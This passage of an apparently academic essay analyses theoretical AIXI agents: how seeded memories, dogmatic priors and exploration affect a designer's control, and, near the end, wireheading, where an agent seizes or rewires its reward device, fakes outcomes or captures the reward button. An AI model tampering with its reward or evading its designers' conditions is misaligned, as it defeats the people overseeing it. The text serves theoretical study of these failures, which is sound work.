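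He gives a simple example of what goes wrong. An agent wants small numbers, and a function assigns a number from 1 to 4 to each of two actions. All 16 such functions are equally likely. The agent tries the first action and gets a 2. It expects 2.5 from the second, so if it looks only one step ahead, it repeats the first action forever, even if the second would give a 1. Its predictions about the first action are perfect throughout. AIXI looks further ahead and will experiment if it has enough time left, but it doesn't always experiment enough to find the best action.

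A designer can extend the guarantee to both actions by choosing each seeded action with a fair coin toss. The expected error for the action taken is then the average of the errors for the two actions. The bound limits the total of these averages, so the errors for both actions together add up to at most twice the bound.

### A small example

In an example world with two lights (red and green), two actions (left and right) and three-step episodes, the agent sees a light before each action, so the target function has to cover $2 + 4 + 8 = 14$ strings. (The earlier three-cycle table had seven entries because its first action came before any observation.) With two possible actions for each string, there are $2^{14} = 16{,}384$ possible tables.

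Suppose the designer wants the agent to press left at the first red light of an episode and right at all other times. Two of the seeded episodes might look like this:

| Lights so far in the episode | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| red (with marker) | left | 1 |
| red, green | left | 0 |
| red, green, red | left | 0 |
| red (with marker) | right | 0 |
| red, green | right | 1 |
| red, green, red | right | 1 |

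These two episodes show three of the 14 strings with both actions. Each of the eight full-length strings needs two episodes, so showing all 14 this way takes 16 episodes, or 48 steps.

The reward might still depend on what the agent did earlier in the episode. Each step has four combinations of light and action, so a rule that takes the whole episode into account has to cover $4 + 16 + 64 = 84$ cases. Sixteen well-chosen episodes settle 36 of them, so $2^{48}$ rules, about 280 trillion, still fit the memories. To exclude all but the intended one, the designer has to combine each of the eight sequences of lights with each of the eight sequences of actions, which takes 64 episodes, or 192 steps.

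AIXI may well need only 16 episodes. A rule that ignores earlier actions usually has a shorter program than one with exceptions for them, so the universal prior gives it more weight. With the extra 48 episodes, AIXI would go from strongly presuming that earlier actions don't matter to being certain of it, at least among rules that depend on nothing before the current episode.

### Why a short target needs few memories

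Now let there be ten colours and ten steps, still with two actions. The number of strings is

$$10 + 10^2 + \cdots + 10^{10} = 11{,}111{,}111{,}110,$$

and the number of possible tables has more than three billion digits. Showing every string with both actions takes 20 billion episodes, which is 200 billion steps, or about 47 times the longest lifetime that Hutter has in mind for his agent. Excluding any dependence on earlier actions takes about ten trillion episodes.

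The first-red rule hardly changes, though. In its program, a two and a three each become a ten. Suppose, for illustration, that a program which supplies the lights and applies this rule is 200 bits long. However many billions of strings the rule covers, the error bound then allows at most 277 surprises (outcomes to which the predictor gave less than an even chance), compared with 27 for a 20-bit program.

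Fewer than one table in a thousand has a program even ten bits shorter than a plain list of its entries. But the designer must be able to state the target, and a rule that fits in 3,000 characters of code takes at most 24,000 bits, plus a constant for the programming language. So the designer can leave out nearly all of the strings for any target a person could write down, and rely on the agent to generalize.

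The number of rewarded steps also has a lower limit. Hutter argues that an agent learning a rule from rewards alone needs rewards that carry about as much information as the rule. A reward of 0 or 1 carries at most one bit, so a 200-bit rule needs about 200 rewarded steps, and an irregular table with 11 billion entries needs about 11 billion.

An agent could learn faster from memories if the observations contained the answers. Hutter's example is chess, which an agent would learn very slowly from a reward for each win and much faster from sample games. In his scheme, each observation is a question with either its answer or a question mark in the answer's place. The agent can learn the rule from the answered questions without any reward, and then needs rewards only to learn that correct answers earn them. A designer who used this method would have to include some unanswered questions in the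 memories, because the agent will see only unanswered questions after the start.

The case for memories is stronger for an agent than for a predictor, because an agent may have to learn through many failed attempts. Suppose that one of $N$ possible actions earns a reward and the other actions give no clue to which one. Any strategy may fail $N-1$ times before finding it, and $N$ is roughly $2^{K(\mu)}$. Hutter proves a limit of this exponential form, up to a constant factor, on the errors of a short-sighted AIXI that predicts a sequence by acting. For a sequence with a complexity of 30 bits, the limit is over a billion errors, ignoring the constant. He suspects that the true limit is proportional to $K$, and he found no sequence that took more errors, but he had no proof.

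Hutter suggests a way around such limits. If the first cycles of the agent's life contain enough information about the environment, in any form, then only the complexity of the environment given that information matters afterwards. This can be a few bits, and an exponential function of a few bits is still small. Hutter had ordinary experience in mind, but his argument applies equally to invented experience, and it is the closest thing in his paper to Tyler's idea.

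### A rule that changes at the start

A limit on the number of surprises doesn't determine when they come. The predictor could get every memory right and still mispredict the first real reward, and the designer cares mainly about what happens from the start onward.

The most obvious danger is a rival hypothesis of the form "this pattern until the start, then another", such as a program that rewards matches during the memories and mismatches afterwards. Like the switching program that fitted Tyler's short record, it fits all the memories. It is less probable than the designer's program only because it is longer, since it has to contain everything in that program, plus the new rule and the time of the change.

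If the change comes at cycle $n$, the time costs about $K(n)$ bits, and the rival's weight falls by a factor of about $2^{K(n)}$. Among the properties of Kolmogorov complexity that Hutter lists is an upper limit on this cost,

$$K(n) \le \log_2 n + 2\log_2\log_2 n,$$

again up to a constant. For a number near a million this is about 29 bits, and most numbers of that size need at least 20 or so. The rival that changes at an unremarkable time such as cycle 739,214 therefore has less than about a millionth of the weight of the designer's rule. Cycle 1,000,000 is a poor choice for the start, because "ten to the sixth" is a much shorter description. If it costs eight bits, the rival keeps 1/256 of the weight.

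Longer memories reduce the weight of the rival hypothesis, although they don't rule it out, because they make its start time a larger number, and larger numbers usually take more bits to specify. Doubling the length of the memories adds about one bit to the number needed to specify a typical start time, which halves the rival's weight.

The designer also has to consider rules that change after the agent starts. An agent that starts at cycle 999,400 and runs for 1,000 steps will pass cycle 1,000,000, and a rule that changes at that cycle has a short description. The safest starting cycle has no easily described numbers between it and the end of the run.

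A program can also identify the start without using a number. In the example with two lights, a designer might show each of the 64 combinations once and then start the agent. "Until every combination has appeared" would then describe the start in a few bits. In general, the relevant measure is the complexity of the start time given the history, which is at most $K(n)$ (up to a constant) and can be far less. The designer can avoid this by repeating the episodes in an irregular order and stopping at an arbitrary point.

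Some rival hypotheses involve no change of rule. For example, the hypothesis that the reward is whatever the reward channel reads also fits every memory, and it differs from the designer's rule only if the agent can tamper with the channel.

### When obedience pays

To find how small the rivals' combined weight must be, suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent has $H$ steps left. Let $w$ be the rivals' share of the total weight of all programs that fit the record. The remaining $1-w$ belongs to programs that keep giving a reward of 1 for each match and 0 for each mismatch.

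If the agent obeys the target function to the end, it can expect at least $(1-w)H$, even if every rival pays nothing. If it deviates now, it loses a point under the designer's rule and gets at most $H-1$ there, while the rivals pay it at most $H$. Obedience is therefore certain to be better if

$$(1-w)H \;>\; (1-w)(H-1) + wH,$$

which simplifies to

$$w < \frac{1}{H+1}.$$

With 1,000 steps left, the guarantee of obedience requires the rivals' combined weight $w$ to be less than 1/1001, or about 0.1%. At $w = 0.0005$, obedience is worth at least 999.5 and deviation at most about 999.0. At $w = 0.002$, obedience is worth at least 998 and deviation at most about 999.0, so the agent may still obey but is not guaranteed to.

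The rivals' combined weight must be no more than that of a single program about ten bits longer than the designer's rule. An agent that lives for a single episode of three steps needs only $w < 1/4$, while one with Hutter's $2^{32}$ cycles ahead of it needs a margin of about 32 bits.

The condition only has to hold at the start. As long as rewards arrive as the designer's rule predicts, and the rivals make the same predictions about observations, $w$ can only shrink. Meanwhile, the threshold rises because fewer steps remain.

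For $H = 1{,}000$, a rough calculation shows that about a million cycles of memories are enough. Suppose that the next 1,000 cycles contain no simple numbers or other landmarks, so that each possible time of change takes at least $\log_2 n$ bits to specify. Suppose also, to be cautious, that the new rule takes no bits to specify. Each of the 1,000 times then contributes at most $1/n$ of the weight of the designer's rule, for a total of at most $1000/n$. The condition on $w$ requires this ratio to be below 1/1000, which holds once $n$ exceeds a million.

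The condition is strict because it allows for the worst possible rivals. These resemble Hutter's HeavenHell environment, where the first action decides whether the agent receives 1 forever or 0 forever. Most rivals are milder. If the rival only swaps the rewards for right and wrong actions, one step reveals which rule is in force, whatever the agent does. A wrong guess then loses the agent one point under either hypothesis, so the agent obeys as long as $w$ is below one half, however long it has to live.

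It also matters that a match earns the highest possible reward. If a rival hypothesis also assigns matches a reward of 1, it gives the agent no reason to deviate, because no other action can earn more. A lower reward for matches would give the agent more reason to consider other actions. If a match earned only 0.1 on a scale that goes up to 1, the same reasoning would require $w < 0.1/(H + 0.1)$, or about one in 10,000 for $H = 1{,}000$.

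A margin of ten bits is also uncomfortably thin because the constant by which complexities differ between universal machines could exceed it. Hutter's theorems can ignore this constant, but here it could change the agent's behaviour. If the chosen machine happened to have a short code for some change of rule, the agent could disobey. A dogmatic prior would be deliberately designed to have this kind of effect.

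For a fixed machine, though, there is reason to think that long enough memories always exist. Hutter reports that AIXI's predictions converge over several cycles, not just one. If a coin chooses the seeded actions, every sequence of $H$ actions has some chance of coming next, so the predictions must converge for all of them. Once the predictions are accurate enough, no plan that departs from the target can look better than following it, because each departure loses a full point in $\mu$. This is only a sketch, and it assumes a finite target function, a finite $H$ and an environment that continues as before. It also doesn't give a usable length, because any particular sequence of 1,000 actions comes up about once in $10^{301}$ tries.

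### What the agent meets after the start

All of this assumes that the start looks like any other moment. Suppose that the designer draws the seeded lights as clean blocks of colour, while the agent's real camera delivers noisy images. The hypothesis "one rule for clean images and another for noisy ones" then fits the record, and it can specify a test for noise instead of a start time. In ordinary life, a sudden change in everything one sees is a good reason to expect other changes, and an agent with a simplicity prior can draw the same inference. An agent that could tell false memories from real ones could also use that difference to mark the start.

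The agent's own behaviour also changes at the start, so the designer must do more than make the observations match. If the actions in the memories are chosen by coin toss, the longest run of right actions in a million steps will be about 20. After the start, an obedient agent takes only right actions and soon passes that length. The rule "after 30 right actions in a row, reward wrong ones" therefore fits all the memories and is only a few bits longer than the designer's rule. To exclude such rules, the designer should write in some runs of right actions longer than the agent's remaining life, each followed by a mistake to show that the rule hasn't changed. This is much quicker than waiting for such runs to come up by chance.

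The rewards after the start matter as much as the memories. If the device works, each reward eliminates the rival rules that predicted something else, and the memories become less important. If the device is missing and the first right action earns 0, the designer's rule is ruled out immediately, however many memories support it, because it predicted a 1 with certainty. All the weight then shifts to the rivals, some of which predict rewards for wrong actions and some of which predict no rewards at all. Without a working device, the memories are therefore guaranteed to control the agent only until the first reward arrives. Tyler's claim allows for this, since it gives the designer control of the reward function as well as the memories.

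Suppose that a device that usually works wrongly gives a reward of 0 for the first real action, at cycle $n$. The agent can explain this as a single error or as a permanent change of rule at that cycle. Both explanations have to specify $n$, so they are about equally complex, and the agent's next action is hard to predict.

The designer can guard against this by putting a few errors into the memories. If 1% of the seeded rewards are wrong, at irregular times, the agent learns a rule that is 99% reliable. One more wrong reward then lowers that rule's weight by a factor of 100, or about 6.6 bits, which is much less than the penalty of 20 bits or more for a rule that changes at an arbitrary time. The errors slightly reduce the advantage of obedience, since a match now earns 0.99 on average and a mismatch 0.01.

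## Choosing the prior or giving demonstrations instead of rewards

An agent that starts with seeded memories acts exactly like an agent that starts with no memories and a suitably different prior. Memories affect AIXI only by changing the weight of each candidate environment. A designer could therefore calculate the changed weights in advance and use them as the prior, or choose other weights that no memories would produce.

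### Seeded memories as a prior

Write $w(\nu)$ for the prior weight of an environment $\nu$, and $\nu(s)$ for the probability that $\nu$ gives to the percepts in the seeded memories $s$ when it receives the actions in $s$. By Bayes's rule, the weight of $\nu$ after the memories is

$$w_s(\nu) = \frac{w(\nu)\,\nu(s)}{\sum_\rho w(\rho)\,\rho(s)}$$

For example, suppose three environments have weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the memories contradict the first and fit the other two perfectly, the new weights are 0, 0.75 and 0.25. Suppose a second agent has no memories, and its only candidates are the second and third environments as they would continue after $s$, with weights 0.75 and 0.25. For every plan, it expects the same reward as the first agent. If it also has the same number of cycles left and breaks ties in the same way, it takes the same actions. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*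 (Leike and Hutter, 2015) includes a proof of the general rule that, after any history, the value of a policy in a mixture is the average of its values in the component environments, using the updated weights.

The new prior is still universal. For any computable environment, some program first replays the seeded percepts and then behaves like that environment. This program keeps nonzero weight because it fits the memories, so seeding does not rule out any computable future.

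Seeding is a limited way of choosing a prior, though, because it can't change the ratio between the weights of two programs that both fit the memories perfectly. Bayes's rule multiplies both weights by the same factor, so a rival hypothesis whose rule changes at the start is hard to get rid of. A designer who sets the weights directly can choose any ratio.

### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter call a prior universal if it gives positive weight to every environment in their class and the weights add up to at most 1. (The class is slightly wider than the computable environments, which makes little difference here.) A designer can therefore put half of the weight on a single environment, and Leike and Hutter show how much control that gives.

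Let $V^\pi_\xi(h)$ be the discounted reward that a universal mixture $\xi$ predicts for following a policy $\pi$ after history $h$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Leike and Hutter prove that for any computable policy $\pi$, any universal mixture $\xi$ and any small number $\varepsilon > 0$, there is another universal mixture $\xi'$ such that $\pi(h)$ is the only optimal action for an AIXI that uses $\xi'$, after every history $h$ that $\pi$ could have produced and for which $V^\pi_\xi(h) > \varepsilon$.

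The proof relies on an environment $\nu$ that behaves just like $\xi$ for as long as the agent follows $\pi$. After the first deviation, $\nu$ gives a reward of 0 forever, which Leike and Hutter call hell. The new mixture is

$$\xi' = \tfrac12\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

As long as the agent obeys, $\nu$ and $\xi$ predict the same percepts, so their weights stay at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ for $\nu$ and $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ for $\xi$. Obeying has a value of at least $V^\pi_\xi(h)$, which is more than $\varepsilon$. Deviating has a value of 0 in $\nu$ and at most 1 in $\xi$, so its overall value is at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is less than $\varepsilon$.

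With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, no deviation can be worth more than about 0.0099. If $\pi$ is worth 0.1, AIXI sticks to it, even if some other action is worth 0.9 under $\xi$ alone. In a bandit problem, where the agent repeatedly chooses between slot machines, a dogmatic prior can keep it forever on any machine that pays something on average. Leike and Hutter also describe an agent that receives a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. A dogmatic prior can make it follow a policy that gets only every third bit right, although random guessing would get half of them.

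For an agent with a finite lifetime, the condition on $V^\pi_\xi(h)$ can always be met. The policy $\pi$ could produce only finitely many histories, and $\pi$ has positive value in $\xi$ after each one, so the designer can choose an $\varepsilon$ below the smallest of these values. AIXI then follows $\pi$ to the end of its life, whatever it observes and whatever rewards it gets. The policy need not be computable in general, because a finite table of its actions is enough.

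Leike and Hutter give a full proof that, for any finite table of responses, there is a universal prior that makes AIXI give those responses from its first action. This is very close to Tyler's conclusion, but it requires the designer to choose the prior, which Tyler's setup does not allow.

One objection is that such a prior is a cheat, since universal priors are supposed to favour simple environments. Leike and Hutter agree that the machine behind it is unnatural, but it is hard to say exactly what is wrong with it. One natural test is whether two universal machines can simulate each other with short programs. Running ordinary programs on the rigged machine takes about $-\log_2 \varepsilon$ extra bits, or 7 bits for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Simulating the rigged machine on an ordinary one takes roughly as many bits as describing the ordinary machine, $\pi$ and $\varepsilon$. If the policy is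 simple, both programs are short, so the rigged machine passes. The test also requires someone to choose the ordinary machine. Leike and Hutter report that Markus Müller tried in 2010 to single out natural machines by how easily they simulate one another, but the probability distribution he was looking for turned out not to exist.

### The indifference prior

Leike and Hutter's other bad prior makes every action equally good. For an agent with two actions and a lifetime of $m$ cycles, they define a machine whose programs all begin with a key of $m$ bits. In each cycle, the machine flips the agent's action if the corresponding bit of the key is 1, then passes the result to an ordinary program. The universal mixture gives every key equal weight, so whatever the agent does, the ordinary programs receive all $2^m$ possible action sequences with equal weight. The predicted percepts therefore don't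 depend on the agent's actions, so all policies are optimal and the agent's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

Seeded memories that end within the first $m$ cycles would also fail under such a prior. The designer might invent a history in which pressing left is always rewarded and pressing right never is. The agent could learn something from this history about the key bits that the memories have used up, but nothing about the next bit, so it would still have no reason to prefer left up to cycle $m$.

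The designer can fix this by making the memories longer than $m$ cycles and letting the agent live beyond them. By then the key has run out, so the programs receive the agent's real actions and learning works again. This is consistent with the argument sketched earlier that long enough memories exist for any fixed machine, and it shows how much the necessary length can depend on the machine. Such a machine is odd because it has no programs of $m$ bits or fewer, but it is still universal.

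### Intelligence and optimality depend on the prior

These results also affect what it means to call AIXI optimal. In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter proposed to use the weighted average reward that AIXI maximizes as a measure of any agent's intelligence:

$$\Upsilon_\xi(\pi) = \sum_\nu w(\nu)\,V^\pi_\nu$$

AIXI has the highest possible score if the measure and the agent use the same prior. Leike and Hutter show that if AIXI instead has a dogmatic prior, it can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. AIXI can also score badly with its own prior unchanged. If the measure gives nearly all its weight to a version of the HeavenHell environment in which only AIXI's first action leads to hell, AIXI scores close to 0 and every agent that starts with a different action scores close to 1. Conversely, every computable policy, even one that does nothing, scores close to the maximum under some universal prior.

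Pareto optimality doesn't depend on the weights, but it is trivial. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, and Leike and Hutter proved that every other policy is too. If another policy does better than $\pi$ in some environment, there is a first history after which the two take different actions. Some computable environment replays that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever for $\pi$'s action and 0 forever for any other. The other policy does worse there, so it doesn't dominate $\pi$.

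The argument that obedience yields a higher expected reward in the seeded case is based on one particular prior, and its conclusion holds only for that prior. It doesn't rely on either kind of optimality.

### What could undo the control

A designer who uses a dogmatic prior has to control only the initial weights, while one who seeds memories has to control both the agent's record and the device that delivers the rewards. The prior needs no such device because the threatened punishment never has to happen. A reward of 0 for the first correct action is enough to disprove the rule that the seeded memories taught, whereas the dogmatic agent keeps following its policy as long as it estimates the policy's value at more than $\varepsilon$.

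The dogmatic prior is also more fragile, because the environment $\nu$ predicts zero reward and a blank observation in every cycle after a deviation. If the agent deviates by accident and then receives anything else, $\nu$ is ruled out completely and the agent goes back to relying on $\xi$. The agent won't test this on purpose, but seeded memories could rule out $\nu$ too if they contain even one invented deviation followed by an invented reward of 1. Anyone combining the two methods must therefore fill the memories with obedient actions only, or define $\nu$ so that the punishment applies only to deviations after the start.

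The designer of a reward device can also borrow the threat. Suppose the device stops paying for the rest of the episode after the first mistake, the memories show this, and the agent's real life is a single episode of $H$ steps. Let $w$ again be the rivals' combined share of the weight. Obedience is worth at least $(1-w)H$. A deviation earns nothing under the designer's rule and at most $H$ under the rivals, so it is worth at most $wH$. The agent is therefore certain to obey if

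$$w < \tfrac12$$

however long the episode is. The device that paid for each match separately needed $w < 1/(H+1)$, or about 0.1% for 1,000 steps. The harsher device shares the weakness of Dewey's all-or-nothing utility function, which gives no guidance after a mistake.

### Agents that explore

A dogmatic prior works only because the agent never tries the actions that the prior predicts will turn out badly. Aslanides points out that a system that only predicts can overcome any bias in a universal prior if it gets enough data, because its data don't depend on its choices. But AIXI's actions affect what data it sees, and Aslanides cites a theorem by Laurent Orseau and Jan Leike on the effect of its lack of exploration. In some environments, the value of AIXI's policy stays exactly ½ below the best possible from some point on, on a scale from 0 to 1.

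Aslanides's thesis on AIXIjs includes a demonstration in which a dogmatic prior prevents a Bayesian agent from exploring. AIXIjs simulations are small, typically running for 50 to 500 cycles with 5 to 100 candidate environments and agents that plan 2 to 12 steps ahead. A demonstration on this scale can illustrate the mechanism, but not how long a dogma would last in an agent that considers every computable environment.

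An agent is asymptotically optimal if the gap between the value of its policy and the best possible value shrinks to zero over time, whichever environment in the class is the true one. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) discusses two asymptotically optimal agents, BayesExp and Thompson sampling. BayesExp mostly acts like AIXI but has phases when it tries to learn as much as it can about its environment.

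Thompson sampling is a simple procedure:

1. Draw one environment at random, with probabilities equal to the current weights.
2. Follow the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon, a period long enough to contain nearly all of the discounted reward. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a tolerance of 1%, this is 44 steps.
3. Update the weights and draw again.

Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) proved in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* that the expected gap between Thompson sampling's value and the optimal value goes to zero for every environment in any countable class, provided the tolerance shrinks over time.

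With the dogmatic prior and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the procedure draws the environment with the threat about 100 times out of 101, and the agent obeys. Otherwise it draws a different environment, whose best policy may well include a forbidden action. If the agent takes that action and the threatened punishment doesn't follow, it stops believing the threat. Each draw lasts 44 steps, so the first draw of a different environment comes after about 4,400 steps on average.

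However, a designer can make the wait much longer. If all environments other than $\nu$ share a weight of $2^{-40}$, the agent needs about a trillion draws to pick one of them, but Hutter's agent runs for only about four billion cycles. Leike and colleagues describe a similar case in which the prior gives nearly all its weight to the universal mixture. That weight never changes, so Thompson sampling acts like the corresponding AIXI most of the time. Leike and colleagues also give no rate of convergence. Exploration prevents the prior alone from controlling the agent permanently, at least if the true environment rewards something else, but Tyler's claim was only about finite behaviour.

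If the reward device works, exploration mostly helps the designer, because the best policy in the true environment is the target function. An agent that explores will tend towards that policy even from a bad prior, though it won't necessarily obey every time. Leike and colleagues construct a class of environments in which a better route may open at some unknown time. In the environment where it never opens, a Thompson sampler still checks the route infinitely often and loses some reward each time.

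Suppose that rival hypotheses, such as one in which the rule changes after the start, have a combined weight of 0.0005. AIXI is then certain to obey for 1,000 steps, because disobeying wouldn't raise its expected reward. A Thompson sampler draws 23 hypotheses in that time and has up to about a 1.1% chance of picking a rival. So the Thompson sampler, which is harder to control through its prior, is also harder to control perfectly through its rewards.

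Exploration can also lose a lot of reward. In one of Leike and colleagues' examples, the first of $n+1$ slot machines pays $1-\varepsilon$, one of the others pays 1 and the rest pay nothing. With $n = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, an agent that always plays the first machine loses 1 point over 100 rounds compared with perfect play. Thompson sampling loses about 50, because it searches for the perfect machine. Some environments also contain traps, from which no later action can recover. An asymptotically optimal agent has to explore these too, since they might contain something valuable. Once caught, it still counts as optimal, because no other action would help. Leike and Hutter note that BayesExp has to take actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

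In some restricted classes of environments, an agent needs nothing extra to escape the influence of its prior. If every state of the world remains reachable and the agent looks further ahead as it ages, even an ordinary Bayesian agent eventually behaves optimally from almost any prior. No punishment can last forever in such a world, so the agent can't be threatened with one.

### Demonstrations instead of rewards

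Ortega instead removes the reward. His universal prior covers programs that generate complete interactions, actions as well as observations. The agent predicts what should come next in the record and draws its action at random from that prediction. This amounts to picking a program at random according to its current weight and doing what the program would do.

The agent must not treat its own actions as evidence. Suppose two programs predict the same observations, but one always presses left and the other always presses right, and they have equal weight. The agent draws an action and happens to press left. If it counted this as evidence, it would rule out the second program and press left forever, purely because of its own coin toss. Ortega therefore updates the weights only on observations:

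$$w(p \mid h) \;\propto\; w(p)\prod_k \nu_p(o_k \mid \text{earlier history},\, a_k)$$

Here $\nu_p$ is the distribution that program $p$ generates. After the agent presses left, the two programs still have equal weight.

The agent needs to see someone else acting. Ortega's example is a list of questions and answers with the last answer missing. With the two lights from earlier, the list might be "red, left; green, right; red, …". At each gap, a random draw decides whether the world or the agent fills in the answer. If the world does, the agent sees the answer as an ordinary observation. The agent must not be able to tell in advance which of them will answer. Its target is the answer that the world would have given.

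Let $\mu$ be the program that generates the world's side of the record, answers included, and let $r$ be an upper limit on the odds that a gap falls to the agent. Ortega proves that

$$\sum_t \mathbf{E}[D_t] \;\le\; r\,\ln\frac{1}{w(\mu)}$$

where $D_t$ measures how far the agent's probabilities are from the target's at its $t$-th gap (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). If the target is a single definite action, $D_t$ is $-\ln$ of the probability that the agent gave to that action, and the sum is then also an upper limit on the expected number of wrong actions.

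The proof uses the fact that a universal predictor's predictions can be worse than the true program's by only a fixed total amount. This limits the divergence at the gaps that the world fills. The agent can't distinguish these gaps from the ones it fills itself, so its expected divergence is the same at both, apart from a factor for how often each kind occurs.

For a world with a weight of $2^{-200}$, the limit is about 139 wrong actions over an infinite life if a fair coin decides whether the agent fills each gap. The limit falls to about 15 if the agent fills one gap in ten, and rises to about 1,250 if it fills nine in ten, because it then sees fewer answers for each one it has to give.

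The agent can therefore learn any computable function from questions to answers, with only finitely many mistakes if the answers are definite. The function may also be random. Unlike a reward maximizer, Ortega's agent can learn to press left half of the time, because it draws its actions from its predictions. In the fair-coin example, its probabilities are off by more than 0.1 at no more than about 6,900 gaps on average.

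Unlike Tyler's claim, this theorem involves no reward function, planning or maximization. It keeps the universal prior and the computable target, and it removes the limit on the length of the observations. But the designer has to demonstrate the wanted behaviour within the agent's observations, and the random draw must keep hiding who will act next. Because the theorem applies to a different kind of agent, it can't settle the dispute with Dewey.

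The theorem doesn't give Tyler correct behaviour from the first action either. A designer might put all the demonstrations into seeded memories and let the agent act only after the start. If the agent can recognize the start, it can then tell which gaps are its own, and the rule "give these answers until the start, then others" fits every demonstration. Ortega names this as one of two ways the guarantee can fail. The other is that the draw depends on what the answer would have been, for instance if the world fills in only the easy answers.

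Ortega's agent can learn to maximize reward, among other behaviours. If the questions described small decision problems with their rewards, and the answers gave the best plans, the agent would act like a reward maximizer on problems of that type. But a reward that the agent itself receives is just another observation, which it may ignore.

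## Would the agent take control of its reward instead?

Ortega's agent may ignore its reward. A reward maximizer can't, but it doesn't have to earn the reward the way the designer intended. If it can reach the device that delivers the reward, it may be able to make the device deliver reward no matter how the agent behaves. Researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in which scientists put electrodes into the pleasure centres of rats' brains. Dewey thought any sufficiently intelligent reward maximizer would do it. If so, a target function would control the agent only until the agent found a way to reach the device.

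### Dewey's argument

Dewey set out the argument in an appendix to his draft titled "Ultraintelligent Reward Maximizers Behave Badly". Welch, in the newsgroup thread that Tyler started, agreed with this part of the draft. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

- A reward maximizer values the reward it receives, and values the designer's task only as a means to that reward.
- The reward comes from something in the world, such as a machine or a person. An intelligent enough agent can predict this source and influence it.
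- The designer's conditions for paying the reward are part of the same world, so the agent can interfere with them too.
- The agent will therefore free the reward from those conditions.

For AIXI, the claim about what the agent values is true by definition, because its formula adds up only rewards. The claim is more controversial for systems that people train with rewards, since training might produce a system that tries to win at chess, for example, without considering reward. Michael Cohen, who has written several papers on this problem with Hutter, replies to this objection in an essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. He grants that such a system could collect a lot of reward at chess. But if a system is repeatedly dropped into unfamiliar video games and plays each one 50 times, it has to find out what produces the reward in each game and then do that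 to do well. Cohen argues that a system with this strategy would find it effective elsewhere too.

An agent can usually influence the source of its reward in more than one way. Arbital's *Environmental goals*, an online article on AI alignment, describes an AI whose designers want it to put an apricot on a plate. A human observer checks the plate and presses a button that rewards the AI. The AI could make fake apricots that fool the observer, take control of the button, change what it senses when someone presses the button, or take over the sensory channel that carries the reward. Each would give it the same reward as a real apricot.

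The argument still lacks a premise. An agent that can take control of its reward will do so only if it expects more reward from doing so than from obeying, and that depends on how much reward obeying brings.

### Why a utility maximizer would behave differently

Dewey contrasted this with a utility maximizer, which tries to bring about futures that score highly by its present utility function. Changing the function would not raise those futures' scores under the present one. He allowed one exception, a utility function that directly values futures in which the agent alters itself.

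Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, put the contrast into two formulas. Let $r_k$ be the reward that arrives in cycle $k$, $\gamma$ a discount factor, and $R_t$ the reward function that is in force now, at time $t$. An agent can maximize either of these:

$$\sum_{k}\gamma^k r_k \qquad\text{or}\qquad \sum_{k}\gamma^k R_t(\text{actions and observations up to } k)$$

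An agent that maximizes the left sum predicts the rewards it will receive, while one that maximizes the right sum predicts future actions and observations, then scores them itself with the function $R_t$. Everitt and Hutter call the second method simulation optimization. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter call it current-RF (reward function) optimization in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*.

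Suppose an agent has 100 steps left and a faulty device that rewards only nine out of ten matches with the target function. It could obey throughout, or spend five steps on wrong actions that rewire the device to give a reward of 1 at every later step. An agent that predicts rewards expects 90 from obeying and 95 from rewiring, so it rewires. An agent that counts matches with its current target function expects 100 from obeying and at most 95 from rewiring, so it obeys.

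Everitt and Hutter prove a general version of this. If an agent adds up the rewards it receives, any history in which every reward is the maximum is optimal, even if tampering produced it. If the agent uses its present function instead, such a history is optimal only if that function also rates it as optimal.

They also refine Dewey's claim about altering the function. A utility maximizer has a reason to protect its utility function only if it expects a changed function to change its later actions. An agent that plans as if it will always follow its present policy has no reason either to alter the function or to prevent its alteration. Foreseeing changes in its later actions doesn't stop a reward maximizer from tampering, because it would protect its aim of maximizing the reward signal but not the function that generates the signal.

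### Welch's and Tyler's replies

Welch thought that Dewey's argument applied just as well to utility maximizers, because an agent of unbounded intelligence would realize that it could modify the hardware that calculates its utility.

Welch is right that the agent may be able to reach the hardware, but an agent that fits Dewey's definition would judge any change by its current utility function. An output of a million would have no value to it unless that function valued large outputs.

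Welch's objection is stronger against machines that fail to meet the definition. A model-free agent learns how much reward to expect from each action without building an explicit model of the world. Everitt and Hutter see no way for such an agent to separate its predictions about the future from its evaluation of them. If a designer put a calculator inside such a machine and called the machine a utility maximizer, it would still learn to raise the calculator's output, as Welch feared.

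Welch also suggested that a designer might defend against this by tying the reward so closely to the rest of the machinery that tampering with it would break the agent's ability to maximize. An agent that tampered would in effect kill itself before it could collect any reward.

Tyler didn't agree that all such systems would wirehead, although he thought it likely for designs like Dewey's unless the designers took special care. He also raised the problem of counterfeit utility, such as how to get a machine to maximize the temperature of a room rather than the reading on its thermometer.

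Under Dewey's definition, the utility function scores outcomes, and the agent estimates the probability of each outcome from its record, which includes its own actions. An agent that has held a match under the thermometer can take this into account, so the high reading shouldn't convince it that the room is warm. This assumes that the agent estimates the probabilities well, and Dewey didn't specify how it should estimate them. If the utility function scores the observations themselves, Tyler's objection succeeds, because a fake reading scores as high as a real one.

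The utility function in Dewey's proof avoids the problem differently, by scoring the agent on whether its actions match those of the agent it copies. A fake observation cannot make a wrong action right. Faking observations is therefore a problem for utility functions with goals in the outside world, such as warm rooms, but not for the one that produces a chosen pattern of actions.

Tyler replied more broadly that a designer can configure either kind of agent to wirehead or not. He thought an agent's behaviour might depend on what it believed about its purpose when it adjusted its own brain. AIXI's formula can use such a belief only as evidence about future rewards, so seeded memories could influence AIXI only by changing how much reward it expects from tampering. In the same exchange, Dewey conceded that his account of wireheading was unconvincing as it stood and called universal action "good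 food for thought".

### The delusion box

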